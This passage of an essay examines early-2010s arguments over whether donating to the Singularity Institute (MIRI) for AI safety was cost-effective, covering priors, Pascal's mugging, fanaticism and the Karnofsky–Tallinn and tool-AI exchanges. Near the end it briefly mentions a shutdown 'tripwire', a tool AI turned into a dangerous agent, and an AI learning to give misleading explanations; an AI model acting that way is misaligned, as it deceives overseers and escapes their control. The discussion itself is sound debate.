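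Karnofsky also wrote that he agreed with the title of Kaas's post and always had. He thought the adjustment defeats the argument for a charity only if the charity can't make a strong case for its own impact and relies on the size of the stakes. Kaas didn't think donors should support whichever charity gives the highest estimate, and he warned that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness. They still disagreed about how strong the case must be and whether MIRI had made it. Karnofsky had already published a critical assessment of MIRI in 2012, for reasons that had little to do with priors.

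### Steinhardt and Christiano

Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who both became well-known AI safety researchers, had disagreed about this in the comments on the Institute's summer 2011 appeal. Steinhardt wrote that a prior should give a low probability to a figure like eight lives per dollar, so believing it would take a lot of evidence. He added that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad general policy, and that someone would have to explain why this argument was different from the others.

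Christiano answered that his own prior contained "no such provisions". He could imagine many worlds in which small amounts of money have outsized effects, and they didn't look especially unlikely to him. He wanted people to state any good reasons to distrust claims of unusual effectiveness and work out how strongly they applied here.

Steinhardt is right about charity in general. Americans gave roughly $300 billion to charity in 2011. If one dollar in 1,000 had saved eight lives, the total would have been 2.4 billion lives in a year when fewer than 60 million people died worldwide. Annual deaths don't limit the number of lives that preventing extinction could save, but at eight lives per dollar, $875 million would be enough to save everyone alive. Opportunities that good must therefore be a tiny part of all giving. Some could still exist, and Christiano was defending only that possibility.

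Steinhardt also guessed that even unlimited funding could reduce existential risk by only about 1 percent, and he thought people judge such small probabilities so badly that this might be a gross overestimate. Christiano doubted that anyone should be so sure that humanity has so little control over its future. If Steinhardt meant one percentage point, the reduction would be equivalent to saving 70 million lives. Even if it cost $10 billion, that would be $143 a life, cheaper than VillageReach. By his figure, AI safety could still be a good cause, provided he hadn't overestimated by more than a factor of about four.

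### Would the method have rejected smallpox eradication?

At the end of 2011, Louie, who had posted the Institute's latest appeal, claimed that if GiveWell had existed a century earlier, it would have argued against funding smallpox eradication, because its method rules out anything being so effective. He credited the point to Shulman, who corrected him, saying he had argued that the priors in Karnofsky's examples would have more or less ruled out the great successes of the past, but hadn't predicted what GiveWell would have done. Karnofsky replied that he was asking for extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, not ignoring them.

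Smallpox eradication looks less extraordinary than the argument requires. The World Health Organization stepped up the final campaign in 1967. By the usual estimates, the campaign cost about $300 million, and the disease had been killing around 2 million people a year. Counting only the first ten years without smallpox, eradication saved 20 million lives at $15 each, or 67 per $1,000. Under the logarithmic prior from the invented example, about one charity in 30 does that well.

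Planners could also make a fairly good estimate, because doctors had used the vaccine since the eighteenth century and whole countries had already eliminated the disease. If the planners were typically wrong by a factor of three, the adjustment would lower the expected value from 67 lives per $1,000 to about 49. A normal prior on the ordinary scale, with a typical charity saving one life per $1,000 and a standard deviation of one, would put the true result 66 standard deviations above the mean, which is what Shulman actually objects to.

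In 1911, however, a century before Louie wrote, the freeze-dried vaccine that later made it practical to reach remote tropical villages didn't exist. A donor then would have been guessing about a future technology, as donors to AI safety were in 2011, and might reasonably have held back.

Smallpox is also the eradication campaign that most people remember. The World Health Organization launched one against malaria in 1955, spent more on it than on smallpox, and abandoned the goal in 1969. Someone who judges bold projects by smallpox alone will expect too much of the next one. Beckstead similarly argued that finding shares that soared doesn't prove that anyone could have known they were cheap. To show that a prior is too narrow, critics need cases where the expected benefit was enormous given what people knew at the time.

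### What evidence would settle the prior

Applying the formula requires knowing how widely charities really differ and how far estimates usually miss, and nobody in this dispute had measured either. Researchers could estimate both from the same historical record. They would select projects using only what donors knew at the start, so that failures are included, and compare the benefit supporters predicted with what happened. The spread of the results would give the width of the prior, and the gaps between predictions and results would give the error.

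GiveWell had part of such a record for global health. Its staff described the estimates they had checked as "extremely rough (and in some cases badly flawed)" in *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*. The deworming mistake was a factor of 100, which is exactly one standard deviation of the error assumed above for Salamon's estimate. That mistake was in a published figure about a common disease and a cheap pill, so assuming an error of the same size for AI safety in 2009 seems generous to Salamon.

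The record of attempts to prevent catastrophes would have to be long to be of any use. Karnofsky had the impression that many past actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation but that few of them had worked out, so he was wary of claims like a "1% chance of saving the world". Kaas replied that a few failures prove little when the supporters only claimed a small chance of success. If ten projects each have a 10 percent chance, all ten will fail 35 percent of the time. It takes about 30 failures in a row before the claims look clearly too high, or about 40 if each project has Salamon's 7 percent chance.

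Donors could also try to reduce the error in the estimate. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up GiveWell post that November, Karnofsky put great weight on separate lines of evidence that agree. In the invented example, four independent estimates of eight lives per dollar would halve the error and raise the expected value from 50 lives per $1,000 to about 335. Vassar's agreement with Salamon's figure hardly counts as a separate estimate, since they worked for the same organisation.

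The most relevant history would be that of people who worked on a technology's dangers long before it existed. A list of 50 such efforts, chosen without looking at how they ended, would show how often early work made any difference once the technology arrived. Salamon had put that chance at 30 percent, and a donor's money was supposed to affect that number on her slide.

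## Were these arguments a form of Pascal's mugging?

Critics of the Institute often compared donating to it to paying a mugger because he promises a fortune tomorrow. The comparison fits a calculation with a tiny probability and 10⁵² future lives better than it fits Salamon's, which used a probability of 7 percent and 7 billion lives. But some critics didn't believe the 7 percent estimate, and they suspected that supporters would have donated without it.

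### The mugger's offer

The name comes from a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, that Yudkowsky published in October 2007. He was writing about how to program an AI, not about charity. One standard way of formalising Occam's razor makes a hypothesis half as probable for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But a very short program can describe a very large number. In the notation Yudkowsky used, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each raised to the power of the next, about 7.6 trillion layers high.

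In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation we live in to kill 3^^^^3 people. He is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he is telling the truth is not nearly small enough to offset the number of lives at stake, so the expected-value rule favours paying. Yudkowsky thought that a person would dismiss the threat but that an AI built to follow the rule would pay. He had no solution, though he would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid.

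Some readers objected that the stranger might just as easily kill the people *because* you paid. But this objection works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. People keep their word a little more often than chance, and with stakes this large, even a slight imbalance favors paying. A later LessWrong commenter had a better reply. The mugger needs you to believe both that enormous payoffs are possible and that paying him is more likely to produce one than anything else you could do with five dollars. You may never be able to rule out the first claim, but the mugger's lack of evidence gives you plenty of reason to reject the second.

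*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay back that much.

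The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected value is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake, if it is one, was to give the same probability for every promise when he had just seen that larger promises are less credible.

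The mugger chooses the payoff after hearing the probability, so he can always make it large enough. Salamon couldn't, because her payoff was fixed at the world population of 7 billion. Even if her project had protected only 1.6 million people, it would have been as cost-effective as VillageReach, given a 7 percent chance of success and the implied cost of $60 million.

### Szabo's "Pascal's scams"

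In a 2012 essay, the computer scientist Nick Szabo applied the worry to real appeals. He warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. According to the LessWrong thread *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, he confirmed that he was talking about people who expected a technological singularity, including Hanson.

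Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion should apparently be willing to spend nearly $1 million worth of effort on it. Szabo replied that outside a lottery, a low probability usually reflects poor evidence. In a passage that an investment blog reposted as *Probability* (2013), he argued that when the evidence is poor, people cannot in practice distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and that a little new evidence could change the figure drastically.

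Being unable to tell the two probabilities apart matters less to an expected-value calculation than it seems to. If they are equally likely to be right, their average is about 1 in 2,000, and the chance at the prize is still worth $500,000, half of what it would be worth if the higher probability were known to be right. The gamble is worthless only if a person is nearly certain that the lower probability is right.

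Szabo also thought that new evidence would lower the probability more often than raise it, because human imagination and bias inflate such estimates. But even an unbiased estimate can fall more often than it rises. If evidence will either multiply a probability by ten or divide it by ten, and the current estimate is the average of those two results weighted by their likelihood, the evidence should lower it ten times out of eleven. So a donor who sees most frightening claims fade can't conclude from this alone that the original estimates were too high. Szabo's argument requires the claims to fade even more often than they would if the estimates were unbiased.

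In the LessWrong thread, a defender of the Institute called the essay a terrible misrepresentation, since Yudkowsky and other staff had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities and said that the danger was quite likely. A critic answered that the Institute's work would also have to be likely to avert the danger. Another defender pointed out that physics gives us reasons to expect every perpetual motion machine to fail, and that nobody had comparable reasons to think safe AI impossible. This is a good argument against putting the chance near zero, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 30 percent.

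One participant suggested that an argument is Pascalian when your best model of the world gives the outcome no chance, and you allow it a small one only because your model could be wrong. By this test, an argument for religion based on the chance of heaven or hell might be Pascalian for most people, but Salamon's argument, with its 7 percent estimate, wasn't, because she thought AI could well kill everyone and people could well prevent it.

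### Yudkowsky's test for the Summit talk

In a 2013 comment on Kaas's post about sceptical priors, Karnofsky wrote that many readers thought "Pascal's Mugging" arguments were enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky had invented the term for something he considered a fallacy, and had said publicly that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from small probabilities of large effects. He asked who these readers were, and a critic pointed him to the discussion of eight lives per dollar.

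Before watching the recording of Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky promised to renounce the argument on MIRI's behalf if it put the chance of safe AI saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less. He said he didn't take on long-term projects with odds that poor, and that donors shouldn't have to either. He thought there ought to be at least one effort with better odds, and that if there wasn't, somebody should start one.

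He then found the slide with the 7 percent figure. He wrote that he didn't necessarily agree with it, but that sane people act on a 7 percent chance of a large payoff, and "it's why you would do an Internet startup". He couldn't find 1 in 2,000 on the slide and asked where it came from.

Kaas got the figure of 1 in 2,000 by converting Salamon's result into the effect of doubling the Institute's budget for one year, so it is Salamon's own estimate at a smaller scale. Her implied $60 million would have paid for about 120 such years, and 120 chances of 1 in 2,000 add up to about 6 percent. If Yudkowsky had seen Kaas's figure by itself, he might have renounced an estimate that he found acceptable on the slide.

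Yudkowsky's own explanation covers this case. He wrote that any large effort that either succeeds or fails will give each extra dollar a tiny chance of making the difference, and that this isn't Pascalian. It would be Pascal's wager only if the *whole* effort had a tiny chance and someone used the huge payoff to shut down further discussion. The original wager is Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God is. Yudkowsky was so tired of hearing the name applied to anything with high stakes that he typed three times in capital letters that the wager is defined by low probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares giving to such causes with voting, as Beckstead had done in 2010.

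Yudkowsky had a different complaint, that the stakes were set too low. Before watching the recording, he called 7 billion "a stupidly low number", because he thought future galaxies mattered far more than anyone now alive. He suspected that someone had chosen two low numbers, perhaps unconsciously, so that the lives saved per dollar would look reasonable. He preferred to compare projects by how much each dollar raised the probability of an "OK outcome" for humanity. The slide partly satisfied him, since it gave 7 billion only as a lower bound.

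These two complaints are in tension. If the galaxies are worth as much as Yudkowsky thought, a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving them is still worth far more than it costs, and so is a one in a billion chance. He could consistently refuse such odds only because he believed the same money could buy better ones. He supported this empirical claim mainly by saying that a planet like ours ought to offer some reasonably likely way to help.

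### Would donors pay without believing the 30 percent?

The critic who had pointed Yudkowsky to the eight lives attacked the last number on the slide, the 30 percent chance that current work is the reason safeguards succeed. The critic asked how any donor could be 30 percent confident of having picked the one organisation whose work would decide whether we live or die. Thiel apparently wasn't that confident, since he gave it only a small fraction of his income.

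The critic had at first treated the 30 percent as the chance of saving the world, and someone rightly objected that it was one step in a chain. Yudkowsky thought 30 percent might even be too low, because anyone who succeeded later would probably owe something to MIRI. But the critic was right that this step should count a later project's success only if the project would have failed without MIRI.

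The critic also described a subtler version of the mugging. Someone announces a 50 percent chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50 percent but pays anyway, because with so many lives at stake, even a much smaller chance seems to justify paying. The critic claimed that LessWrong's discussion of the talk had followed the same pattern, starting with an indefensible 30 percent and ending with the view that the number didn't matter. Pascal himself started with even odds that God exists, then argued that the odds made no difference.

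Some supporters argued this way, including one who claimed that a dollar would save 10¹⁸ lives after assuming only a one-in-a-billion chance of advanced AI. With Salamon's figure of 7 billion lives, a donor can lower the probability only so far before the argument fails. The table changes only her 30 percent estimate, keeping her other three estimates and the $60 million.

| Chance that current work is why safeguards succeed | Chance that the whole effort saves the world | Cost per life |
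|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.7 percent | $0.11 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 390 | $3.35 |
| 0.2 percent | 1 in 2,000 | $17 |
| 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 64,000 | $545 |

A donor could therefore replace the 30 percent with 1 percent and still prefer AI safety to VillageReach without thinking about galaxies. The critic's complaint is stronger near the bottom of the table, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 64,000. AI safety still has the higher expected value there, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that he would disown the argument at such odds. Anyone who keeps giving at those odds is relying on the size of the stakes in the way he rejected, even if they count only present people.

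### What the leverage penalty costs

Pascal's instinct in the alley, to believe bigger promises less, can be turned into a rule. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky called it a leverage penalty and credited the idea to Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, because the people affected must far outnumber those who decide. Under this rule, the probability you assign to being one of the deciders, before looking at any evidence, is therefore roughly 1 in *N*.

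The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer. If he promises to save *N* people, the chance that he can do it is about 1/*N*, and the expected number saved is about one, whether *N* is a thousand or 3^^^3. Only evidence can improve the offer. Suppose he tears open the sky, and you judge this a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. For a large enough *N*, the expected number of lives becomes

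$$\frac{1}{N} \times 10^9 \times N = 10^9$$

so you should pay him. The number he names has dropped out, and what counts is how strong his evidence is.

The rule has an odd consequence that gives the essay its title, a reference to Muggles, the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. If *N* is a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, no evidence that could reach a human brain would be strong enough to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. You would remain certain that the mugger couldn't save that many people even as you stood under the burning sky. In Yudkowsky's story, a physicist rejects a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data perfectly, because it implies that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people.

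Multiplying by the evidence, as above, at least makes you act on what you see. But you would be handing over five dollars while insisting that it had practically no chance of doing any good, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. He said that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong and start listening. He admitted that this was logically inconsistent, but defended it because no real mind can work out everything its beliefs imply. He also thought the leverage rule still needed the penalty for complexity. With leverage alone, the mugger's offer works out at one life for five dollars, which is a very good price, and adding up all the similar offers anyone could imagine would still give an infinite total.

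None of this gives donors an easy reason to dismiss existential risk. Yudkowsky took the future to hold roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and put the prior chance of being among the 100 billion humans who could decide its fate at about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes take in far more than that in a second. You can be confident that you live on Earth, early in its history, by looking around the room.

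Yudkowsky then imagined a donor who might be one of 10,000 people behind the project that saves the galaxies. He argued that being on Earth accounts for nearly all of the improbability, and that the experience of clicking a donation button easily accounts for the rest. But clicking the button shows only that you gave to *an* existential-risk charity, not that you gave to the one that succeeds, which was the point his critics disputed. Yudkowsky himself thought that applying the leverage penalty to real charities was probably a bad idea.

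### Matthews and Alexander on very small numbers

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, criticised the astronomical version in 2015. He started from Bostrom's 10⁵² possible future lives and supposed that someone gave MIRI $1,000. If the gift cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, but if it cut the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it would save an expected 10⁻¹³. Matthews thought the argument depended on telling these two probabilities apart, and he had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to do so.

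The blogger Scott Alexander replied that we can tell the two probabilities apart, because nothing anyone encounters in practice is as unlikely as the smaller one, which he read as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sweeps him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper drifts over his body, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second time running. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives 10⁻⁶⁵. By Matthews's smaller number, a donation was therefore ten times less likely to help than all of this was to happen in a given second.

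Even Matthews's larger number is very pessimistic. If $1,000 buys a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷, then Salamon's $60 million buys less than one chance in a trillion. By her own estimates, $1,000 bought about one chance in 860,000, which is more than 100 billion times as much.

Matthews was also wrong that the argument needs someone to tell the two numbers apart. As with Szabo's pair, a donor can average them. Someone who thinks each number equally likely should expect the gift to save 5 × 10³⁴ lives. VillageReach would save more lives in expectation only if the donor's confidence in the larger number were below about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Matthews's example does show that a person who applies the expected-value rule to 10⁵² lives can hardly ever find a reason not to give, which is troubling. But that is an objection to the rule or to the figure of 10⁵² lives, and better knowledge of the risk would do little to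 answer it.

Alexander's story also leaves out donations that do harm. If a donation is nearly as likely to hurt as to help, its net effect can be extremely small even without the tornadoes in his story. In 2013, a LessWrong commenter worried that MIRI's research might help someone build the dangerous AI it was trying to prevent. If $1,000 raised the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, the expected loss would be 10³⁵ lives. Stakes that large make it more important to know whether a donation helps or harms, but no easier to find out.

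Alexander added that Matthews would still face the same argument about asteroids if he rejected AI safety on these grounds. The yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is known fairly well and is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, and the same 10⁵² lives are at stake. He also defended using made-up numbers in general, provided they are believable. For instance, 80,000 Hours estimated that an average doctor adds four years of healthy life a year by practising medicine and 300 by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Those figures could be wrong by a factor of 50 and donating would still be better. Matthews's two numbers differ by a factor of 10⁴⁸, and comparisons of careers don't have to allow for errors that large.

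Alexander agreed that the argument from tiny probabilities was philosophically shaky, and said that people concerned about AI rarely used it. Less than a third of his own giving went to causes connected with existential risk, and he admitted that he couldn't justify keeping the share so low except as a way of staying sane.

### Thresholds, ceilings and fanaticism

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), put his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is just high enough to dismiss the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue. Salamon's whole effort is well above both thresholds, but a $1,000 gift to it, at 1 in 860,000, is above only Monton's.

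It seems arbitrary to draw the line at one number rather than another ten times larger. A more serious problem, also described on the EA Forum, is that the same risk can fall on either side of the line. An existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, we would have to take that risk seriously when we measure it per century but ignore it when we measure it per minute. Likewise, Salamon's donor would have to count a single gift of $1,000 but ignore two gifts of $500.

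*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a LessWrong post, defended ignoring probabilities below some threshold. It argued that very small probabilities break a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, but conceded that some arbitrariness remained. Applying the threshold to everything people might do together is one way to reduce that arbitrariness. An EA Forum commenter imagined spending $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, in ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of saving humanity, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does, and the commenter thought this a good use of the money. If each grant's chance were one in a trillion, the combined chance would be about 1 in 100,000, and the commenter was much more sceptical.

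This comes close to Yudkowsky's view that a donor should judge the whole effort rather than each dollar separately. The donor must still decide what counts as the whole effort. AI safety research might be one effort, or part of a larger one that includes asteroid searches and vaccines. A weak project can then pass the test if it is grouped with strong ones.

Another option is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra life adds something but the total never exceeds a limit. A badly chosen ceiling leads to terrible choices. One LessWrong commenter tried the formula 1 − 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of people living good lives. Ten people for certain score 0.99, while a 90 percent chance of 3^^^3 people, with a 10 percent chance of none, scores only 0.9, so anyone using the formula would choose the ten. Karnofsky suggested a far more generous ceiling, under which a huge happy civilisation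 might be worth only three times as much as today's 7 billion people. Salamon's argument still holds under that ceiling.

The remaining option is to accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, beats a modest good that is certain. Few people find this attractive, but Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) how hard it is to avoid. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9 percent of the time, then for one worth 100 years whose chance of working is 0.1 percent lower than the last, and so on. Each trade looks sensible. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

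Someone who thinks the trades were a mistake has to say which one was. Refusing any particular trade means turning down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1 percent drop in the chance of getting it. If no trade was a mistake, then either the last ticket is better than the first, or a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Adopting a threshold or a ceiling means refusing a trade at some point.

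Hayden Wilkinson accepts the last ticket in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his objections to the alternatives is that they can make our choices depend on people we can't affect. With a ceiling on total value, for example, the importance of saving lives today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, because their lives already count toward the ceiling. An EA Forum contributor asked in *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* why we shouldn't just be extremely confident that muggers are lying. The contributor presents this as the most promising response to Beckstead and Thomas, but concedes that we would still end up taking some long shots. LessWrong writers were still debating thresholds and bounded value in October 2025, 18 years after Yudkowsky's post.

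The choice between these views matters a lot for some donations and very little for others. The table shows how each view applies to two imaginary $60 million projects that would secure a future of 10⁵² lives, one with Salamon's 7 percent chance of success and the other with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

| Rule | 7 percent chance | One-in-a-trillion chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism: plain expected value | 10⁴³ lives per dollar | 10³² lives per dollar |
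| Ignore projects with a chance below one in a million | 10⁴³ lives per dollar | Nothing |
| Value can't exceed three times the present 7 billion lives | 24 lives per dollar | About $3 billion per life |

A donor who accepts the 7 percent figure should prefer AI safety to VillageReach under all three rules. Among donors who put the chance at one in a trillion, only the fanatic should. Donors can't use any of these rules to decide which of the two projects the Institute resembled, because that depends on what it could do with their money.

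## Would a donor's money have made the difference?

The last estimate on Salamon's slide was a 30 percent chance that, if safeguards saved the world, current work would be the reason. It was the only one of her four estimates about the work a donor would pay for. Even if the other three were right, a donation could still achieve nothing.

### How wrong the 30 percent could be

If Salamon's 30 percent was a hundred times too high and the right number is 0.3 percent, eight lives per dollar becomes 0.08, or $12.50 a life. GiveWell's more recent estimates for its best charities are several thousand dollars a life. Compared with $4,500 a life, Salamon's original estimate is 36,000 times better, or about 24,000 times after adjusting for inflation. Ignoring inflation, the 30 percent would have to fall to about 1 in 120,000 for the two to be equally cost-effective.

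Hardly anyone has an opinion about odds of 1 in 120,000. It is easier to imagine a donor who suspects the research is irrelevant to the AI people will eventually build, but would accept Salamon's number if it were relevant.

| Confidence that the research is irrelevant | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | $0.13 |
| 90 percent | $1.25 |
| 99 percent | $12.50 |
| 99.9 percent | $125 |
| 99.997 percent | about $4,500 |

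To prefer a health charity, a donor who accepts the rest of the slide needs either near certainty that the research is irrelevant or a different kind of objection, for example that extra money wouldn't buy more of the research, or that the research does harm. (A donor with a sceptical prior would trust the rest of the slide less too.)

### What the next dollar buys

Let $P(C)$ be the chance that the whole effort averts a catastrophe if people spend $C$ dollars on it, and let $N$ be the number of lives at stake. Salamon's method gives the first of these two quantities, but a donor needs the second:

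$$\text{average} = \frac{P(C) \times N}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{marginal} = P'(C) \times N$$

$P'(C)$ is how much the chance rises with one more dollar. It equals the average rise per dollar if every dollar adds the same amount. But suppose the first $10 million of her implied $60 million pays for the best ideas and produces half of the 7 percent. Each of those dollars then saves about 24 lives, and each of the remaining $50 million saves about five, although the average is still eight.

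The marginal effect can also be higher than the average. If a research team is useless until it has $5 million, the gift that completes the sum has far more effect than the average gift, but the first $500,000 achieves nothing unless the rest arrives. A gift can also lead other donors to give more or less. If a donor gives $10,000 more and Thiel responds by giving $10,000 less, the Institute's research doesn't change, and the donor has in effect funded whatever Thiel does with the $10,000 he kept.

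The Institute was much smaller than it hoped to be. In early 2011 its staff told GiveWell that it spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. They liked having a slight surplus in case a good conference or recruit came along. With more money they might have improved their living and working space, or funded Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition. A team to build Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork for one.

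An extra dollar in 2011 would therefore mostly have gone into reserve. It might still have helped pay for the team later, if the team ever formed. Karnofsky concluded that the Institute wasn't really asking for new donors. He wondered whether to tell existing donors to "hold" or "sell", as if they owned shares. In the discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a LessWrong reader worried that the lack of a plan for growth could be self-fulfilling, because GiveWell might rate the Institute lower for it.

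### Karnofsky and Tallinn

The staff named Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky decided that his best next step was to talk to him. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) covers their call and about six weeks of emails. Tallinn agreed that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. If it had more money, he wanted it to expand the search for answers and build tools that would make AI development safer, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AI down if it starts behaving unexpectedly.

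Karnofsky thought it was much too early for the Institute's work, "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He expected people to have specialised programs that were very good at, say, philosophy long before anyone built an AI with general intelligence. A team with such a program, he thought, could quickly redo the years of work that donors were funding in 2011 and go much further.

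Tallinn answered that they couldn't assume such a team would turn up in time. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the timing isn't ideal. He gave general AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky didn't find that unreasonable. He had called the Institute's work premature because of how many inventions would come first, even if they took only a few years.

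Karnofsky also expected general AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that someone could turn such a system into something far more dangerous by connecting it to a very simple program. For example, the program might repeatedly query the system for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he didn't see how the Institute's work would help, because a greedy or malicious owner wouldn't bother with research on Friendly AI.

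Near the end of their exchange, Tallinn tried to sum up what Karnofsky had to believe, which was that there was at least a 99 percent chance that the first general AI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all this at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent, because so many things had to be true together. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for the time being.

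Even if Karnofsky were 99 percent likely to be right about the future of AI, Salamon's arithmetic would give $12.50 per life. A donor could therefore still prefer the Institute to a health charity, as long as the Institute was good enough to succeed in the remaining 1 percent of cases. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes his takeaway that they disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use AI.

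### The 2012 assessment

In 2010 Karnofsky promised GiveWell's readers a fuller account of why he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) published that account, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012 on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute, but Karnofsky said the specific arguments were his own.

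First, he doubted that anyone could make a Friendly AI safe by working out its goals in advance. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the theory and found no mistake, he thought switching on the AI would have a more than 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The designers might have misstated their values, stated them correctly without foreseeing the consequences, or given the AI a faulty picture of the world. In his experience, complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way.

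His alternative was the Google Maps idea, which he now called "tool" AI. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve a goal. The agent then carries it out, while the tool explains the action and its likely results to a person, who decides what to do. Since nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, he thought general AI would too. People could use it to study the safety problem and test their ideas before building any agent. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing on this option.

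He also thought the Institute's story depended on too many things happening in a particular way, and he saw an over 90 percent chance that its idea of "Friendliness" would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Yudkowsky replied that tool AI is simple to describe in English but not to program. A programmer would have to work out how the machine understands what the user wants, models the world, searches for a plan and explains it, and each of these could go wrong. An accurate explanation of a chess computer's move would have to describe a search through billions of positions, and a machine told to give explanations people like might learn to give misleading ones. He thought judging whether a tool was safer than an agent would take the same experts the Institute wanted to hire. He also listed eminent AI researchers who had proposed other solutions, to show that the Institute hadn't overlooked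 an obvious one.

Muehlhauser gave a similar answer to the complaint about irrelevance. The Institute wanted specialists who could tell which research was likely to matter as AI developed, and wasn't betting on one design. That makes irrelevant work less likely, but a donor then has to believe that the Institute could find such people and manage them well, which Karnofsky also doubted.

If each of Karnofsky's two 90 percent estimates cuts Salamon's figure tenfold, the cost is again $12.50 a life. Karnofsky would have objected to this use of his numbers, but it suggests that these doubts alone weren't enough to rule out a donation. His criticisms of the organisation, and his suspicion that its work did harm, matter more.

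### An organisation that had not tried the obvious things

Karnofsky thought the Institute had written an enormous amount without answering his basic objections. Few impressive people had endorsed its specific arguments. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but from what he had heard them say, he suspected they disagreed with the Institute about the danger. He saw no great achievements to support the staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational, and thought they spent most of their time on things other than AI. Someone also stole $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

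In 2011 GiveWell suggested that the Institute prove itself by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition software. The staff worried that publishing ideas useful for building general AI could work directly against their mission. That worry is reasonable, but withholding those ideas also removes one of the few ways an outsider could have checked their ability.

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, saw a draft before publication and agreed with much of the criticism of the Institute. In the comments, he wrote that since September 2011 the Institute had gained a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and several people checking the bank accounts. He claimed only that it was reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

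Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened without more money than the Institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed in public. Most of the improvements had cost very little, he wrote, and were "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Now he was happy to ask, and thought the Institute needed money most.

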